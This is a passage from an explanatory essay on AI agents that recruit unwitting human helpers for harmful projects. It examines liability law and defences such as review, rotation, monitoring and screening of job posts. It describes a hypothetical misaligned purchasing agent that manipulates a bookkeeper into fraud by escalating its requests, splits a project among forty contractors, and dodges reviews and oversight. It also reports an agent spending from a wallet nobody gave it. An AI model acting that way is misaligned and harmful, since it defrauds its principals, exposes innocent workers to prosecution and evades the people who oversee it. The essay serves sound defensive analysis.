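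Under the Australian rule that the guide explains, a court can also combine the organiser's acts with the helper's. If a swindler posts a fraudulent order and sends an unsuspecting courier to collect the goods, the two acts together make up the crime. A court could presumably combine forty contractors' jobs in the same way, and prosecutors would not have to prove that the contractors were innocent. Splitting up a project therefore does little to reduce a human organiser's guilt.

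But the doctrine applies only if there is a guilty person to whom a court can attribute the helper's act. For example, some crimes can be committed only by public officials, and under the Australian rule an outsider who forces an official to commit one is not guilty of it. The same problem arises for every crime when an AI uses the helper, because the law does not recognise an AI as a person.

### Wilful blindness

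The US Supreme Court set out its test for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a dispute about deep fryers. According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the Hong Kong company Pentalpha copied a fryer made by the French firm SEB. Pentalpha bought its sample in Hong Kong, where the fryers had no US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't tell him that the design was a copy. He didn't find SEB's patent and wrote a letter clearing the product.

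The lawyer was an unwitting helper, since he gave an honest opinion based on the facts his client chose to share. The Court could see no motive for withholding the rest except to let the company deny knowledge later. So if a human organiser keeps helpers ignorant, prosecutors may be able to use that as evidence of the organiser's guilty mind.

The Court held that a person is wilfully blind only if she believes there is a high probability that a fact is true and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning it. The Model Penal Code is stricter on the helper because it doesn't require her to have avoided anything. Someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact is true counts as knowing it, unless she actually believes it is untrue. If the bookkeeper strongly suspects fraud at request 7 and carries on, she may meet the Code's test but not the Court's. If she also asks a colleague not to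 tell her what he has heard about the supplier, she probably meets both.

Not every state accepts these tests. In *State v. Nations*, reproduced in Open Casebook, a Missouri court noted that the legislature had left the Code's high-probability rule out of the state's criminal law. Prosecutors therefore had to prove that the defendant actually knew.

Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented in *Global-Tech*, partly because a person can see a high probability of wrongdoing and still conclude there is none. He also doubted that wilful blindness is always as bad as knowledge, and suggested that the answer may depend on why the person chose not to look. The bookkeeper may be avoiding the supplier's file to protect herself, or because she can't believe that a system her employer trusts would steal. She might not know which reason is hers, and a court would have trouble telling.

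### How the bookkeeper becomes liable

A contractor in version B is almost certainly innocent. The translator has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of working for a harmful client, on the invented odds used earlier. That is far from a high probability, and probably too low even for recklessness. Recklessness would also require her to be conscious of the risk, and most translators aren't thinking about it when they translate a price list.

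Suppose prosecutors charge the bookkeeper with helping to steal from the firm. Up to request 4 she has made an honest mistake about where the money is going, though she may have broken office rules. By request 6, when she is approving payments that nobody else has checked, a jury might decide that she should have seen the risk. That would be negligence, which is rarely enough for a theft conviction. She becomes reckless if it occurs to her that the supplier may not exist and she approves the payment anyway. By request 8 she is probably aware of a high probability that the supplier does not exist, and many American courts could then treat her as if she knew it.

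English law is more lenient toward someone charged as a helper. Krook cites *Johnson v. Youden* (1950), in which the court held that an accessory must know "the essential matters" that make up the crime. But the bookkeeper approves the payments herself, so prosecutors might charge her as the main offender.

The bookkeeper must have a guilty mind when she acts, so what she realises at request 8 doesn't make her help with request 3 a crime. But she may not know that, and even if she does, she would have to convince an investigator that she believed the earlier reasons. Escalation can therefore turn an innocent helper into a liable one who has a reason to keep quiet. If she stops, it is still too late to call off the payments she has already made. The judges in Saunders's case reasoned that a man who orders a killing is not an accessory if he clearly calls it off beforehand, according to the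 case note *Rex v Saunders and Archer*.

The contractors face much less risk at trial, but even if they are innocent, they may be jailed while the police investigate, as the Spiderweb drivers were.

### Contribution and complicity

Philosophers disagree about whether someone who helps without knowing it can be complicit. In the 2000 book *Complicity*, Christopher Kutz argued that people are accountable for a shared wrong if they intentionally take part in it, even if their own part makes no difference. One of Kutz's examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, where so many aircraft took part that a single crew hardly affected the outcome, but each crew shared responsibility for the bombing. Lepora and Goodin's framework, described earlier, requires a contribution to the wrong but not an intention to take part in it.

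The translator is not complicit on either view, since she intends only to help a client sell goods and nobody could expect her to know better. The two views differ on the bookkeeper at about request 5. If she still believes the agent's reasons, she is not intentionally taking part in a theft, so she is not complicit under Kutz's principle, but she may be under Lepora and Goodin's if she should have looked in the file.

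"Unwitting complicity" is a contradiction if complicity requires intending to take part in the wrong, but it is possible if culpable ignorance is enough. "Unwitting contribution" describes the translator better on either view.

### When nobody is guilty

Even if the police work out everything that happened in version B, they may find that nobody is guilty of a crime. The contractors didn't know what they were part of, the owners who gave the agent its job didn't intend a theft, and the developer didn't foresee one. The AI planned the theft but is not a legal person. Krook calls this a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for harm done by machines whose makers can't predict what they will do.

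Krook works through five scenarios and asks in each whether the user, the AI, the developer and the helper would be liable. Only one of the twenty answers is a clear yes, for a user who deliberately tells an agent to commit a crime. Ten depend on what somebody knew, intended or neglected, and nine are no. Five of those nine are for the AI itself, one in each scenario, so the count makes the liability gap look wider than it is. Without the AI, four of the fifteen answers are no. The gap also exists only where nobody is liable, so the number of no answers is a poor guide to how often it would arise. It is most likely in cases like version B, where the agent is misaligned and the helpers know nothing.

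In version A, a court may be able to convict the bookkeeper, who had no part in planning the theft. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on blame for what AI systems do, warns that liability may fall on the nearest human, however little control that person had. After a fatal incident involving an Uber self-driving test car in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the safety driver. Krook expects a similar temptation to blame the helper when an agent's user is anonymous, since the helper may be the only person the police can identify.

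### Who should pay

Krook considers punishing the AI and rejects the idea. A user could simply start another copy, while punishing a whole model would affect copies that had done nothing. The paper proposes changes for people and companies instead:

- Users would be strictly liable, meaning liable whatever their state of mind, for risks that are common knowledge. Krook compares them to the keeper of an animal known to be dangerous.
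- Deliberately getting round an AI's safeguards would be a crime.
- Developers would be strictly liable for risks to society as a whole, much as chemical companies are for some kinds of pollution. A court could also infer a company's state of mind from its policies and systems.
- Helpers would be strictly liable for common-knowledge risks too, although the paper's discussion of helpers develops only a milder proposal, a duty to take reasonable care when working for an AI.

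Strict liability seems unfair to unwitting workers. At the odds given earlier, the translator would have to turn down about 2,000 honest clients to avoid one harmful one. English law once penalised people for deaths they had not intended. Crofts notes that they forfeited their goods even if the Crown pardoned them because the death was an accident. Few people would want to apply that rule to someone who translated a price list. Limiting liability to risks that are common knowledge would help, because it could cover jobs such as passing on large sums for a stranger without covering translation.

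A duty of care is fairer, but how much care is reasonable? According to a well-known formula, which Krook mentions while noting that it is disputed, a person is negligent if

P × L > B

P is the chance of harm, L is the size of the loss, and B is usually the cost of the precaution that would prevent it. Suppose the fraud would cost the firm $200,000. A 1 in 2,000 chance of that is an expected loss of $100, which would justify quite a lot of checking for a $25 job if the checking reliably exposed the fraud. The translator could ask the client, but she would probably just get a cover story. If asking exposes the fraud one time in fifty, it is worth only $2, or a minute or two of her time. The bookkeeper can open the supplier's file, which takes almost as little time and is far more likely to reveal something.

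It is also unclear whom strict liability for helpers would deter. The translator can't avoid a crime she has no way of seeing, and sending her to prison doesn't punish the AI. The rule could even help the AI by discouraging helpers from going to the police. At present, a contractor who discovers what her work was for has little to confess. If she were guilty regardless of what she knew, she would have the bookkeeper's reason to keep quiet from her first job onward. Developers and users are better targets for liability, since they can test an agent, limit what it may spend and watch what it does.

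The firm may not need a new criminal offence to get its money back, because it can already sue the developer for negligence or for selling a defective product. Krook thinks negligence would be hard to prove, since an agent's actions are difficult to foresee and English courts don't usually find professionals negligent if they followed a responsible practice in their field. Negligence becomes easier to prove as agents' misbehaviour becomes better known, because a developer can hardly call an action unforeseeable after publishing a list of similar incidents.

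### Laws and bills

Several American legislatures have tried to make such lawsuits easier. California's AB 316 stops people who develop, modify or use an AI from arguing in their defense that it acted autonomously. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) justifies this rule on the grounds that courts may struggle to apply ideas such as foreseeability to systems that behave unpredictably. According to the website Humanoid Liability, the law took effect on 1 January 2026 and does not create strict liability. The Vermont General Assembly's *H.855* (2026) proposed the same rule in nearly the same words.

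These rules might affect the bookkeeper, since she arguably "used" the agent. If the owners sued her, she might not be able to defend herself by saying that the AI had caused the loss by itself, though she could still argue that she had behaved reasonably. A bill in the Missouri House of Representatives would go further and make the owner or user who employed an AI responsible for harm it caused. The developer would be liable only for negligence or a defect.

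In October 2026, U.S. Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The European Union planned an AI liability directive but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and renewed calls for legislation.

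All of these deal with compensation, whereas the gap Krook identifies is in criminal law. According to an analysis on the website Just Security, prosecutors find it hard to hold developers liable because they usually have to prove that a defendant acted knowingly or specifically intended to further a crime. A company that sells a general-purpose model to millions of customers seldom does either.

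Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed a way around this in September 2026. According to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*, a company that owns, controls or distributes an AI product would be criminally liable if the product took part in a crime. The company could face fines, payments to victims, a court-ordered monitor or a suspension of its business in the state. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reports that his office did not release the full wording, so it is unclear whether prosecutors would have to prove any guilty mind at the company. The legislature can't consider a bill before March 2027 unless it holds a special session.

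If the proposal became law as Uthmeier described it, the purchasing agent's developer could be guilty even though no contractor was. The firm could also be guilty, despite being the victim of the theft, because it controlled the agent. The bookkeeper's liability would still depend on what she knew.

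## Countermeasures against escalation

By request 8, the bookkeeper's inbox holds nearly everything an investigator would need. The agent depends on nobody reading the eight emails together, and on the bookkeeper finding it easier to continue than to explain herself. So the firm has to have someone read the whole series and make it easy for her to stop.

### Limits fixed before the first request

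In a 1992 experiment, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw compared ways to get people to drop a failing choice. Participants picked one of two beers for extra marketing money, learned that it had done badly, and then divided a further sum between the two. They gave less to the failing beer if they had set minimum targets beforehand and planned to change course if the beer missed them. They also gave less if a bad result was less threatening to them, or if they expected others to judge how they had made the decision rather than how it turned out.

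For the bookkeeper, the equivalent of a minimum target is a written limit, such as no payment without both a delivery note and a second signature. The firm probably has such rules already, and the agent got past them by supplying a reason for each exception. The owners need to decide in advance who can grant exceptions. If only an owner can, requests 4 and 5 go to someone who sees every exception requested in the firm. The bank can also enforce the limit by releasing money only after two people approve, so that the bookkeeper can't grant request 5 even if she wants to. The drawback is that some honest suppliers will be paid late when the manager is away, unless the firm names a deputy.

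People are poor at predicting where they would stop. In Crissy's account, an Israeli businessman couldn't tell his interrogators what he would have done for a million dollars, and added, "We are only human." This is a fair argument for choosing a limit before being offered money or finding an excuse to go further.

Simonson and Staw's result about judging the decision process is useful at request 4. If the firm gives the bookkeeper credit for opening a supplier's file, she gains from opening it even when the supplier is genuine, whereas if the firm looks only at results, she gains only when she finds a fraud.

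### Keeping the first request in view

The bookkeeper naturally compares each request with the one before. Request 8 has only a few more missing invoices than request 7, but it looks absurd next to request 3, in which the supplier asked to be paid a week early and all the papers were in order.

Reeck and Ariely ran the closest test of making people see the whole series. In one of their later experiments, people did much the same task with dots, but "left" now paid ten times as much as "right". Between trials, 40 of them saw how much they had earned so far, and the other 39 saw how often they had answered "left" and "right". Of those who saw their earnings, 18 ended up giving the higher-paying answer every time, compared with 4 of those who saw their answers. Afterwards the two groups judged cheating about equally harshly, so the count probably worked by making people notice what they were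 doing, not by changing their principles.

A firm could easily copy this. When request 8 arrives, the approval screen could show that the bookkeeper has approved four payments with something missing, all to the same supplier. But the participants had only two possible answers to count, whereas the bookkeeper sees several kinds of irregularity. The firm would have to count all of them together, because separate counts of missing delivery notes and missing signatures would be small and look harmless.

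Reeck and Ariely also tried interrupting people. After a round in which 78 students could cheat for money, the researchers let them choose between keeping the unequal pay for the next round and switching to a flat 2.5 cents per answer. The flat rate removed any reason to lie, but even students who never lied would earn less under it. More than half chose it, and their answers in the next round showed no bias, as expected. The experiment had no comparison group without this choice, so it can't show that the pause itself made anyone more honest.

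About 68% of the fairly honest students chose the flat rate, but only 5 of the 15 who had been cheating continuously did. The people who most need a voluntary way out seem least likely to take it, although 15 people is a very small group. This pattern suggests that the firm should schedule the interruption rather than rely on the bookkeeper to ask for one at request 6.

Welsh and colleagues, whose participants cheated more when temptation grew gradually, tested a simpler remedy. They had some participants complete words such as "secure" and "vigilance", then write down an outcome they strongly wanted to avoid and how they would avoid it. This reduced cheating in the final round. Exercises that rely on exposing people to particular words have a poor record in replications, so the writing is probably the part worth keeping. Before the agent starts work, the bookkeeper could write half a page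 on the signs of a fake supplier she might see in her own work. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* reports the researchers' advice that managers deal with minor lapses before they grow. At the firm, someone would ask about the missing delivery note in the week it goes missing.

### A reviewer with nothing to defend

A person who didn't approve the earlier payments has no reason to justify them. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated Staw's experiment on the two company divisions with 400 people recruited online. After bad news, people who had made the first choice gave the chosen division an average of $8.4 million of the new money, while those who had inherited the choice gave $7.0 million. After good news, the averages were $11.5 million and $9.0 million.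 Overall, having made the choice raised the amount by 0.41 standard deviations. This means that a random person who had made the choice would give more than a random person who had inherited it about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

That supports bringing in somebody new, but it also corrects Staw's original experiment. In Staw's data, having made the choice mattered more after bad news. Dhanda and colleagues found no clear sign of this, and their participants gave less money after bad news than after good, the reverse of Staw's result. So people may be less stubborn about failure than Staw's experiment implies, and somewhat attached to their own choices even when all seems well. It is therefore worth bringing in a new reviewer before anything looks wrong.

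Most of this evidence comes from studies of imaginary companies. But Kenneth Dunegan studied a working organisation and found conditional support for separating responsibility for the first decision from responsibility for later ones.

An ordinary second signature is weaker protection than it seems. A manager who countersigns every few weeks sees the same gradual change as the bookkeeper, and Gino and Bazerman's experiments on inflated estimates suggest that the manager may also fail to notice it. A better check is to have someone read the whole file at once, preferably someone who has never dealt with the supplier. Reading eight emails and eight payments takes perhaps 15 minutes.

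Banks get a similar result by requiring staff to take leave. American regulators advise them to keep staff in sensitive posts off work for at least two consecutive weeks a year while someone else does the job, because many frauds need constant attention to stay hidden. A stand-in who receives request 6 did not receive requests 1 to 5, so she sees only a request from software to skip a countersignature.

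But the agent can easily avoid detection if leave comes only once a year. If the requests come three weeks apart, the first missing delivery note comes in week 9 and request 8 in week 21. Leave that starts at a random point in the year has about a 23% chance (12 weeks out of 52) of starting between the two. A review every 13 weeks has a 92% chance of falling in that period. The agent may see the staff calendar and wait until the leave is over, so reviews should come without notice. An absence can also help the agent, which used the manager's holiday as an excuse at request 5, so whoever goes on leave needs a stand-in with the same powers and duties.

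Regular rotation limits escalation further. If two bookkeepers swapped suppliers every six weeks, the agent could make about two requests before it had to start again with somebody else. But a bookkeeper who has dealt with a supplier for years is most likely to notice that its new invoices look odd, and the firm would lose that familiarity.

### A way to stop

At request 6 the bookkeeper can keep approving requests or tell the manager what she has already approved. If she expects to be fired for what she admits, she will probably keep approving them. The owners could promise in advance that employees who report their own irregular approvals, and who gained nothing from them, will keep their jobs. They can't promise that the police won't investigate, but her early approvals were honest mistakes, so she is probably more worried about losing her job.

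With the invented figures from the comparison of the two strategies, the project has a 24% chance of exposure if she reports 50% of her refusals. If the promise raised her reporting rate to 90%, the chance of exposure would be 43%, even if she were no more likely to refuse. More refusals would raise it further.

Research on commitment gives this only mixed support. Simonson and Staw found that people abandoned a failing course of action more easily when a bad result was less threatening. But Dunegan's findings from one organisation did not support the related remedy of reducing the risk of a project's failure. Someone could also abuse the promise by stealing for a year and confessing the day before an audit. Limiting the promise to people who gained nothing would prevent most such abuse.

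Organisers benefit from making it hard for recruits to stop. According to the Washington Institute, Iranian officials allegedly told the same businessman to intimidate Israelis who had taken on missions and failed to complete them. An employer's promise wouldn't help those recruits, who would need protection as well as leniency.

### Public warnings

Israel started a national campaign against spying for Iran, "Easy Money, Heavy Price", in July 2025, a month after the two countries' twelve-day war. Cyprus Mail's *National advertising blitz urges Israelis not to spy for Iran* (2025) describes two 20-second videos, one of a father eating with his family and one of a man drinking with friends. In a caption, viewers are asked whether 5,000 shekels (about $1,500) is worth ruining their life or family. They are also told that people who took Iran's money are now in prison and that the penalty can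 be 15 years. Shin Bet, the security service, devised the ads with the government's public diplomacy office to run on radio, large websites and social media.

This is a good message for somebody who hasn't started and knows who is paying. It is less useful to the recruits who thought they were photographing an unfaithful spouse, because "don't help the Iranian enemy" doesn't seem to apply to them. It may even give somebody who has already sprayed the graffiti a reason to keep quiet, since it warns of the prison time he faces but, at least in the versions described, doesn't offer a way out of his situation.

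At the launch, officials counted more than 25 cases of alleged recruitment over the previous year. A year later, police counted more than 60 cases with indictments, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Rabbis emerge as key voices warning Israelis about Iranian spy recruitment*. Officials were still struggling to contain the problem and had turned to rabbis for help. Some of the warnings were in Yiddish. At least nine of the cases involved ultra-Orthodox suspects.

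The increase doesn't show that the campaign failed. The two counts cover different periods, and a successful campaign might produce more reports and so more arrests. Iran was also trying harder. In May 2026 thousands of Israelis received text messages offering money for intelligence work. A former Shin Bet official said his wife was getting one every other day, and that Iran might be satisfied with one or two recruits out of thousands. A campaign that persuades 99% of people to ignore such messages could still leave an organiser like that with enough helpers.

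Germany's campaign, "Kein Wegwerf-Agent werden!" ("Don't become a disposable agent!"), began in September 2025. The federal criminal police, the BKA (2025), ran it with three intelligence services. It asked social media users to report recruiters and not respond to them. It addresses ignorance more directly than the Israeli ads do, because it warns people that they may not learn who their client is or what the task is for.

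In *Einsatz und Gefährdungslage durch sogenannte Wegwerfagenten (Low Level Agenten)* (2026), its answer to questions from the AfD party in parliament, the German federal government (Bundesregierung) wrote that the campaign had achieved its aim because it had attracted public attention. Attracting attention is a low standard for a campaign meant to stop people from becoming saboteurs. Outsiders can't judge the campaign by a higher standard, because the government keeps the number of known recruitment attempts secret and federal prosecutors don't record which of their cases involve such disposable agents.

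According to the same answer, the normal penalty for working as a foreign agent has been six months to ten years in prison since April 2026. Before that it was a fine or up to five years. Heavier sentences may discourage people from starting, but they also give a recruit who has done one small job more to fear from coming forward. German courts have long been able to reduce or waive the penalty for agents who stop voluntarily and tell the authorities what they know. The press release that launched the campaign mentions the ten years but not the possibility of a reduced or waived penalty, which anyone who has already taken a first job needs to know about.

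Ukraine's security service, the SBU (SSU, 2026), warns people about Russian operatives who pose as its officers to recruit them. The operatives send forged summonses, threaten people with invented criminal charges, and offer to drop the charges in return for "tasks", which can range from carrying a parcel to arson. The service says that it and the police uncovered dozens of such attempts in 2026. It tells people that it never sends official documents through messaging apps or sets tasks of this kind. People can report an approach by phone, by email or through a chatbot called "Burn the FSB-man" (the FSB is Russia's security service).

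The Ukrainian campaign gives the best defence of the three against requests that escalate gradually, because its rule applies to the first message, whatever the size of the task. Someone who knows the rule doesn't have to decide whether carrying one parcel is all right.

No government seems to have published a measurement of how its campaign affected recruitment. Arrests would be hard to use because there are so few of them. Suppose Israel had shown its ads in only half of the country, and each half would normally have 30 cases in a year. If the ads prevented a third of the cases in their half, the result would be 20 against 30, a gap that could easily be chance. Calls to a hotline are more frequent and would be a better measure. A firm can do better still by occasionally sending its own staff a fake request, as many already do with fake phishing emails, and counting how many people question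 it.

### Rules and tests for AI developers

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI practices that use subliminal or deliberately manipulative techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only if the practices cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Requests 1 to 3 harm nobody, so a regulator who looked at them separately would find nothing to ban.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among four large-scale risks that signatories must assess in their most capable models. The code mentions influence across many turns of conversation, and people who can't detect it, but it focuses on the targeting of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. A bookkeeper in one firm doesn't fit either group. If the same misaligned agent worked in ten thousand firms, the bookkeepers together might count as a large population.

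Companies' safety frameworks have treated manipulation differently. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its Preparedness Framework and said it would address the risk through rules on how its models behave and how customers use them. That September, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models whose manipulative abilities someone could misuse to cause severe harm. This threshold concerns people misusing a model, so it doesn't directly cover an agent that manipulates someone for an aim of its own.

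*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* explains the tests behind DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro. About two-thirds of the participants had one chat of at least five turns with the model, and the rest only read information cards. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in every chat, and told it to use manipulative techniques in some chats and not to deceive in the others. On public policy, the model used at least one manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8% when told not to deceive. Yet it changed people's views on policy about equally well under both instructions, and more effectively than the cards did. In finance and health, it did better on some measures when told to manipulate.

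A monitor that counts manipulative cues could therefore miss an effective persuader. Measuring what people do afterwards, as DeepMind also did, is more promising. In its experiment, for example, participants could sign a petition and then give up part of a bonus for the cause. But the experiment took place in one session and didn't test whether signing the petition made people more likely to give up the money. It provides little evidence of what a model could get from one person over five months.

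Longer tests are possible, since people in the study of hidden persuasion about basic income talked to a chatbot for twelve weeks. A developer could also have an agent work with the same simulated employee in a simulated office for several months, then compare its last requests with its first. This would be much cheaper, but DeepMind's model used more manipulative cues with simulated people than with real ones, so the results might not carry over to real people. Results from one country might not carry over to others either. In DeepMind's experiments, participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

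The firm can already look for escalation in the purchasing agent's sent mail, without waiting for better tests. Developers could make this easier by grouping the agent's requests by recipient, in the order they were sent, with the exceptions marked. A second AI system could read each group weekly and alert an owner to any escalation, as long as its instructions are to judge the whole series. It should preferably be a different model from the purchasing agent, since a copy might share the agent's aims.

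### Why the contractors need something else

Nearly all of these measures rely on a history between the agent and one helper, which the translator in version B doesn't have. She receives only one request, so no later request can cross a limit she set at the start. A reviewer new to the case would find only a price list in her file. Rotating helpers wouldn't help either, because the agent already uses a new person for every job.

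She would have nothing to confess in response to a promise of leniency, and a warning against suspicious offers wouldn't stop her from accepting an ordinary one. These measures would start to help only if the agent came back to her with larger jobs, as it might with the contractor who collects the post. Otherwise, reviewers would need to look at the client's history, which is spread across forty people who have never met.

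## Countermeasures against compartmentalization

None of the forty contractors can see the whole project, so detecting it requires someone to look at several of their jobs together. The freelance site can do this for jobs posted on it, a payment company can see who pays whom, and the contractors could compare what they know. When the organiser is an AI agent, the firm that runs it may be able to see the most, because its records of the agent's activity contain all forty jobs unless the agent has found another account and another source of money.

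The owners would also understand such a list better than any contractor. A designer would see a letterhead as an ordinary job, but the owners would want to know why the software that buys their toner is ordering one for another company. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* proposes that the software connecting agents to outside tools should block high-risk hiring until a person approves it. A letterhead would not count as high-risk, so the firm would do better to require approval for every hire, or at least to read a weekly list of hires.

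This fails if the agent hires through an account the firm doesn't know about, in which case only outsiders can connect the jobs. An agent could plausibly do this, since one of OpenAI's agents has already spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it.

### Money laundering as a model

Banks have dealt with a similar problem for decades. In the United States, a bank must report cash deposits or withdrawals of more than $10,000 in one day. Someone who wants to avoid the report can split the money into smaller deposits, perhaps made by several people at several banks, so that no cashier handles a reportable sum.

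Dividing money for this purpose is a crime called structuring. A person can commit it alone or with others, with any amount of cash, at one or more institutions and on one or more days, according to *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), which FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime office, issued jointly with four banking regulators. FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* gives the maximum sentence as five years, or ten in aggravated cases.

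To convict someone of structuring, prosecutors have to prove only that the defendant meant to avoid the cash transaction report, not that the money came from a crime, according to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033 Structuring*. The organiser has that intent, but a helper who deposits cash for a stranger without knowing why does not.

A law could hardly ban the division of work in the same way. Six deposits of $5,000 look odd because one deposit of $30,000 would have been less trouble. But design and translation are separate jobs, and an honest importer would divide them just as the agent does. The ban would have to depend on the client's wish to hide something, which prosecutors would usually discover only after finding the project.

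The reporting duties are a more useful model than the offence because a bank can connect transactions without knowing what crime they belong to. Since 1987, banks have had to add together a day's cash transactions if they know the same person is behind them. They must also file a suspicious-activity report on transactions of $5,000 or more if they have reason to suspect a customer is evading the reporting rules.

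However, the system produces far more reports than anyone reads. According to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, banks and other businesses filed about 167 million cash reports in the ten years to 2023. Law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal, though some agencies also search copies on their own systems. The $10,000 threshold dates from 1972. If it had risen with inflation, it would have reached about $72,880 by 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90% fewer reports in each of those ten years.

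Raising the threshold has a drawback too. GAO estimated in an earlier report that doubling both dollar limits would have cut cash reports by 65% in 2018 and suspicious-activity reports by 21%. Law enforcement agencies worried about losing that information.

Many sums just below the limit are innocent. A restaurant, for example, may take $9,000 in cash most weekends. In its 2025 answers, FinCEN told banks that a sum near $10,000 does not by itself require a suspicious-activity report. *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, adds that a senior Treasury official thought much of the effort spent on reporting legitimate businesses for structuring was unnecessary.

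None of these rules would cover the purchasing agent's forty fees, which are not in cash and total about $1,000. Regulators had planned to make financial firms keep records of some cross-border transfers of $250 or more, but they withdrew the plan in November 2026 and left the threshold at $3,000, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026). Even the $250 threshold would have been ten times the fee for a typical job on RentAHuman.

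Banks can detect more money laundering if they combine their data. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks, has tested this in two projects. Usually, each bank applies its own rules to its own customers. BIS's *Project Aurora Phase 2* reports that, compared with this arrangement, combined analysis in the first project detected three times as much money laundering, with up to 80% fewer false alarms.

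The second project, BIS's *Project Hertha*, had more modest results. Analysis across a whole payment system helped banks find 12% more illicit accounts, and 26% more when the behaviour was new to them. BIS reports that the banks alone found 44% of the illicit accounts and the payment system alone found 39%. Finding 12% more would raise the banks' share to about 49%, so about half the accounts would still go undetected.

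Both projects used artificial transactions with the laundering built in, and real launderers may be harder to find. Hertha's methods also worked much less well when they were not trained on confirmed cases. This is a serious problem for detecting an AI that is dividing up a project, since there are no confirmed cases to train on.

Companies that make DNA to order have a similar problem, because each company sees only its own orders. Many of them check orders for dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate use for the product. Biosecurity specialists have also proposed ways for companies to compare suspicious orders without revealing customers' research, which is often a trade secret. However, DNA companies have a list of things to look for, and nobody could make a useful list of the ordinary requests, such as one for a letterhead, that might contribute to harm.

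### Seven rules for job posts

A freelance site can start by screening job posts. Mehta and Deshkumar tried seven simple rules on the 303 jobs they collected from RentAHuman. Some rules flag particular requests, such as creating accounts or helping with one-time passcodes. One flags jobs that move payment or conversation to an outside app such as Telegram, and another flags low-paid jobs open to many workers. Together the rules flagged 52 posts, of which the researchers considered 51 abusive and one harmless.

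The rules would probably do worse in practice. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote them after labelling the posts, so they knew what the rules had to catch. When the rules flagged two posts that one of the coders had considered borderline, the researchers looked again and counted both as abuse. They also didn't count obvious tests and spam as false alarms. A fairer test would use new posts, preferably from another site.

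The abuse was also crude. Some clients openly asked for a hundred new accounts with shared passwords. The researchers acknowledge that a more careful client could choose different words or, as in structuring, split a job for many workers into several smaller ones.

The rules flagged the jobs that involved phoning a library, although none of the seven rules concerns phone calls. Something else in those posts must have triggered them, perhaps the pay or the instructions for sending in the answer. If the client changed that detail, the post would just be a request to phone a library and ask when it opens, which no sensible rule would flag. The rules also wouldn't flag a request for a letterhead or a price list unless the agent asked the contractor to use an outside app.

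False alarms also matter more when abuse is rare. The rules flagged one of the 252 posts that the researchers considered harmless, or about 0.4%. On RentAHuman, roughly one post in six was abusive, so nearly every flag was correct. Suppose one job in 10,000 is harmful on a larger site, and the rules catch every harmful job. Among a million jobs, they would flag 100 harmful ones and about 4,000 harmless ones. Staff would have to check about 41 flags for each harmful job they found, and honest clients would have to wait for those checks.

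### Identifying the client

Since the posts reveal so little, a site could also find out more about who is posting them. RentAHuman lets account holders change their display names at any time, and one account used three names for 20 jobs. Human clients have also changed their names on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. *Turkopticon* (Irani, 2025), a history of a workers' group on that site, describes how a company called AI Insights rejected 70,000 one-cent tasks in 2022, so it did not have to pay for them. According to the group, Amazon later admitted that the rejections were unfair. By then the company was using another name, and an Amazon representative asked the group whether it knew the new name.

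A site can prevent this by verifying each client's identity and showing one permanent number for them, whatever name they use. That would connect the client's jobs to each other and to a person whom the police could visit, though it would not reveal what a job is for. The agent might get around the check by buying verified accounts from people. One RentAHuman client tried to buy verified accounts at a financial service this way, for $150 each. At that price, a separate account for every job would cost $6,000, on top of $1,000 for the work, and everyone who sold an account would be another witness.

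The site could also tell workers when the client is an AI. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act, which began to apply in August 2026, already requires developers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The rule should cover an agent that messages the translator about her work, but it is less clear that it covers a job listing she only reads. A misaligned agent might also conceal that it is an AI despite its design, in which case the developer's legal duty would not help the translator.

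Sites can identify some posts by AI agents without relying on the agents to be honest. RentAHuman, for example, records which posts came through its connections for software, so it could label them, as Mehta and Deshkumar propose. An agent that used an ordinary web browser would still pass for a person.

The label should make the translator only slightly more suspicious. If AI clients were ten times as likely as others to have a harmful project, the chance that her client had one would rise from about 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 200, using the invented figures from earlier. Nearly every AI client she turned away would still be honest. The label would be more useful to someone the client asks to rent an address or sign as a company director, because that person could ask which human is responsible.

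Zittrain worried that online workers can't judge what they are contributing to. Clients could be made to name the final customer and state the purpose of the work, but honest clients often have reasons for secrecy. A company may reasonably not want its rivals to learn about a product from a job advertisement. Silberman and Irani mention in *Operating an employer reputation system* that LinkedIn used an intermediary to have business cards transcribed under the name "Oscar Smith", and that a Google speech-recognition project hired people as "Project Endor".

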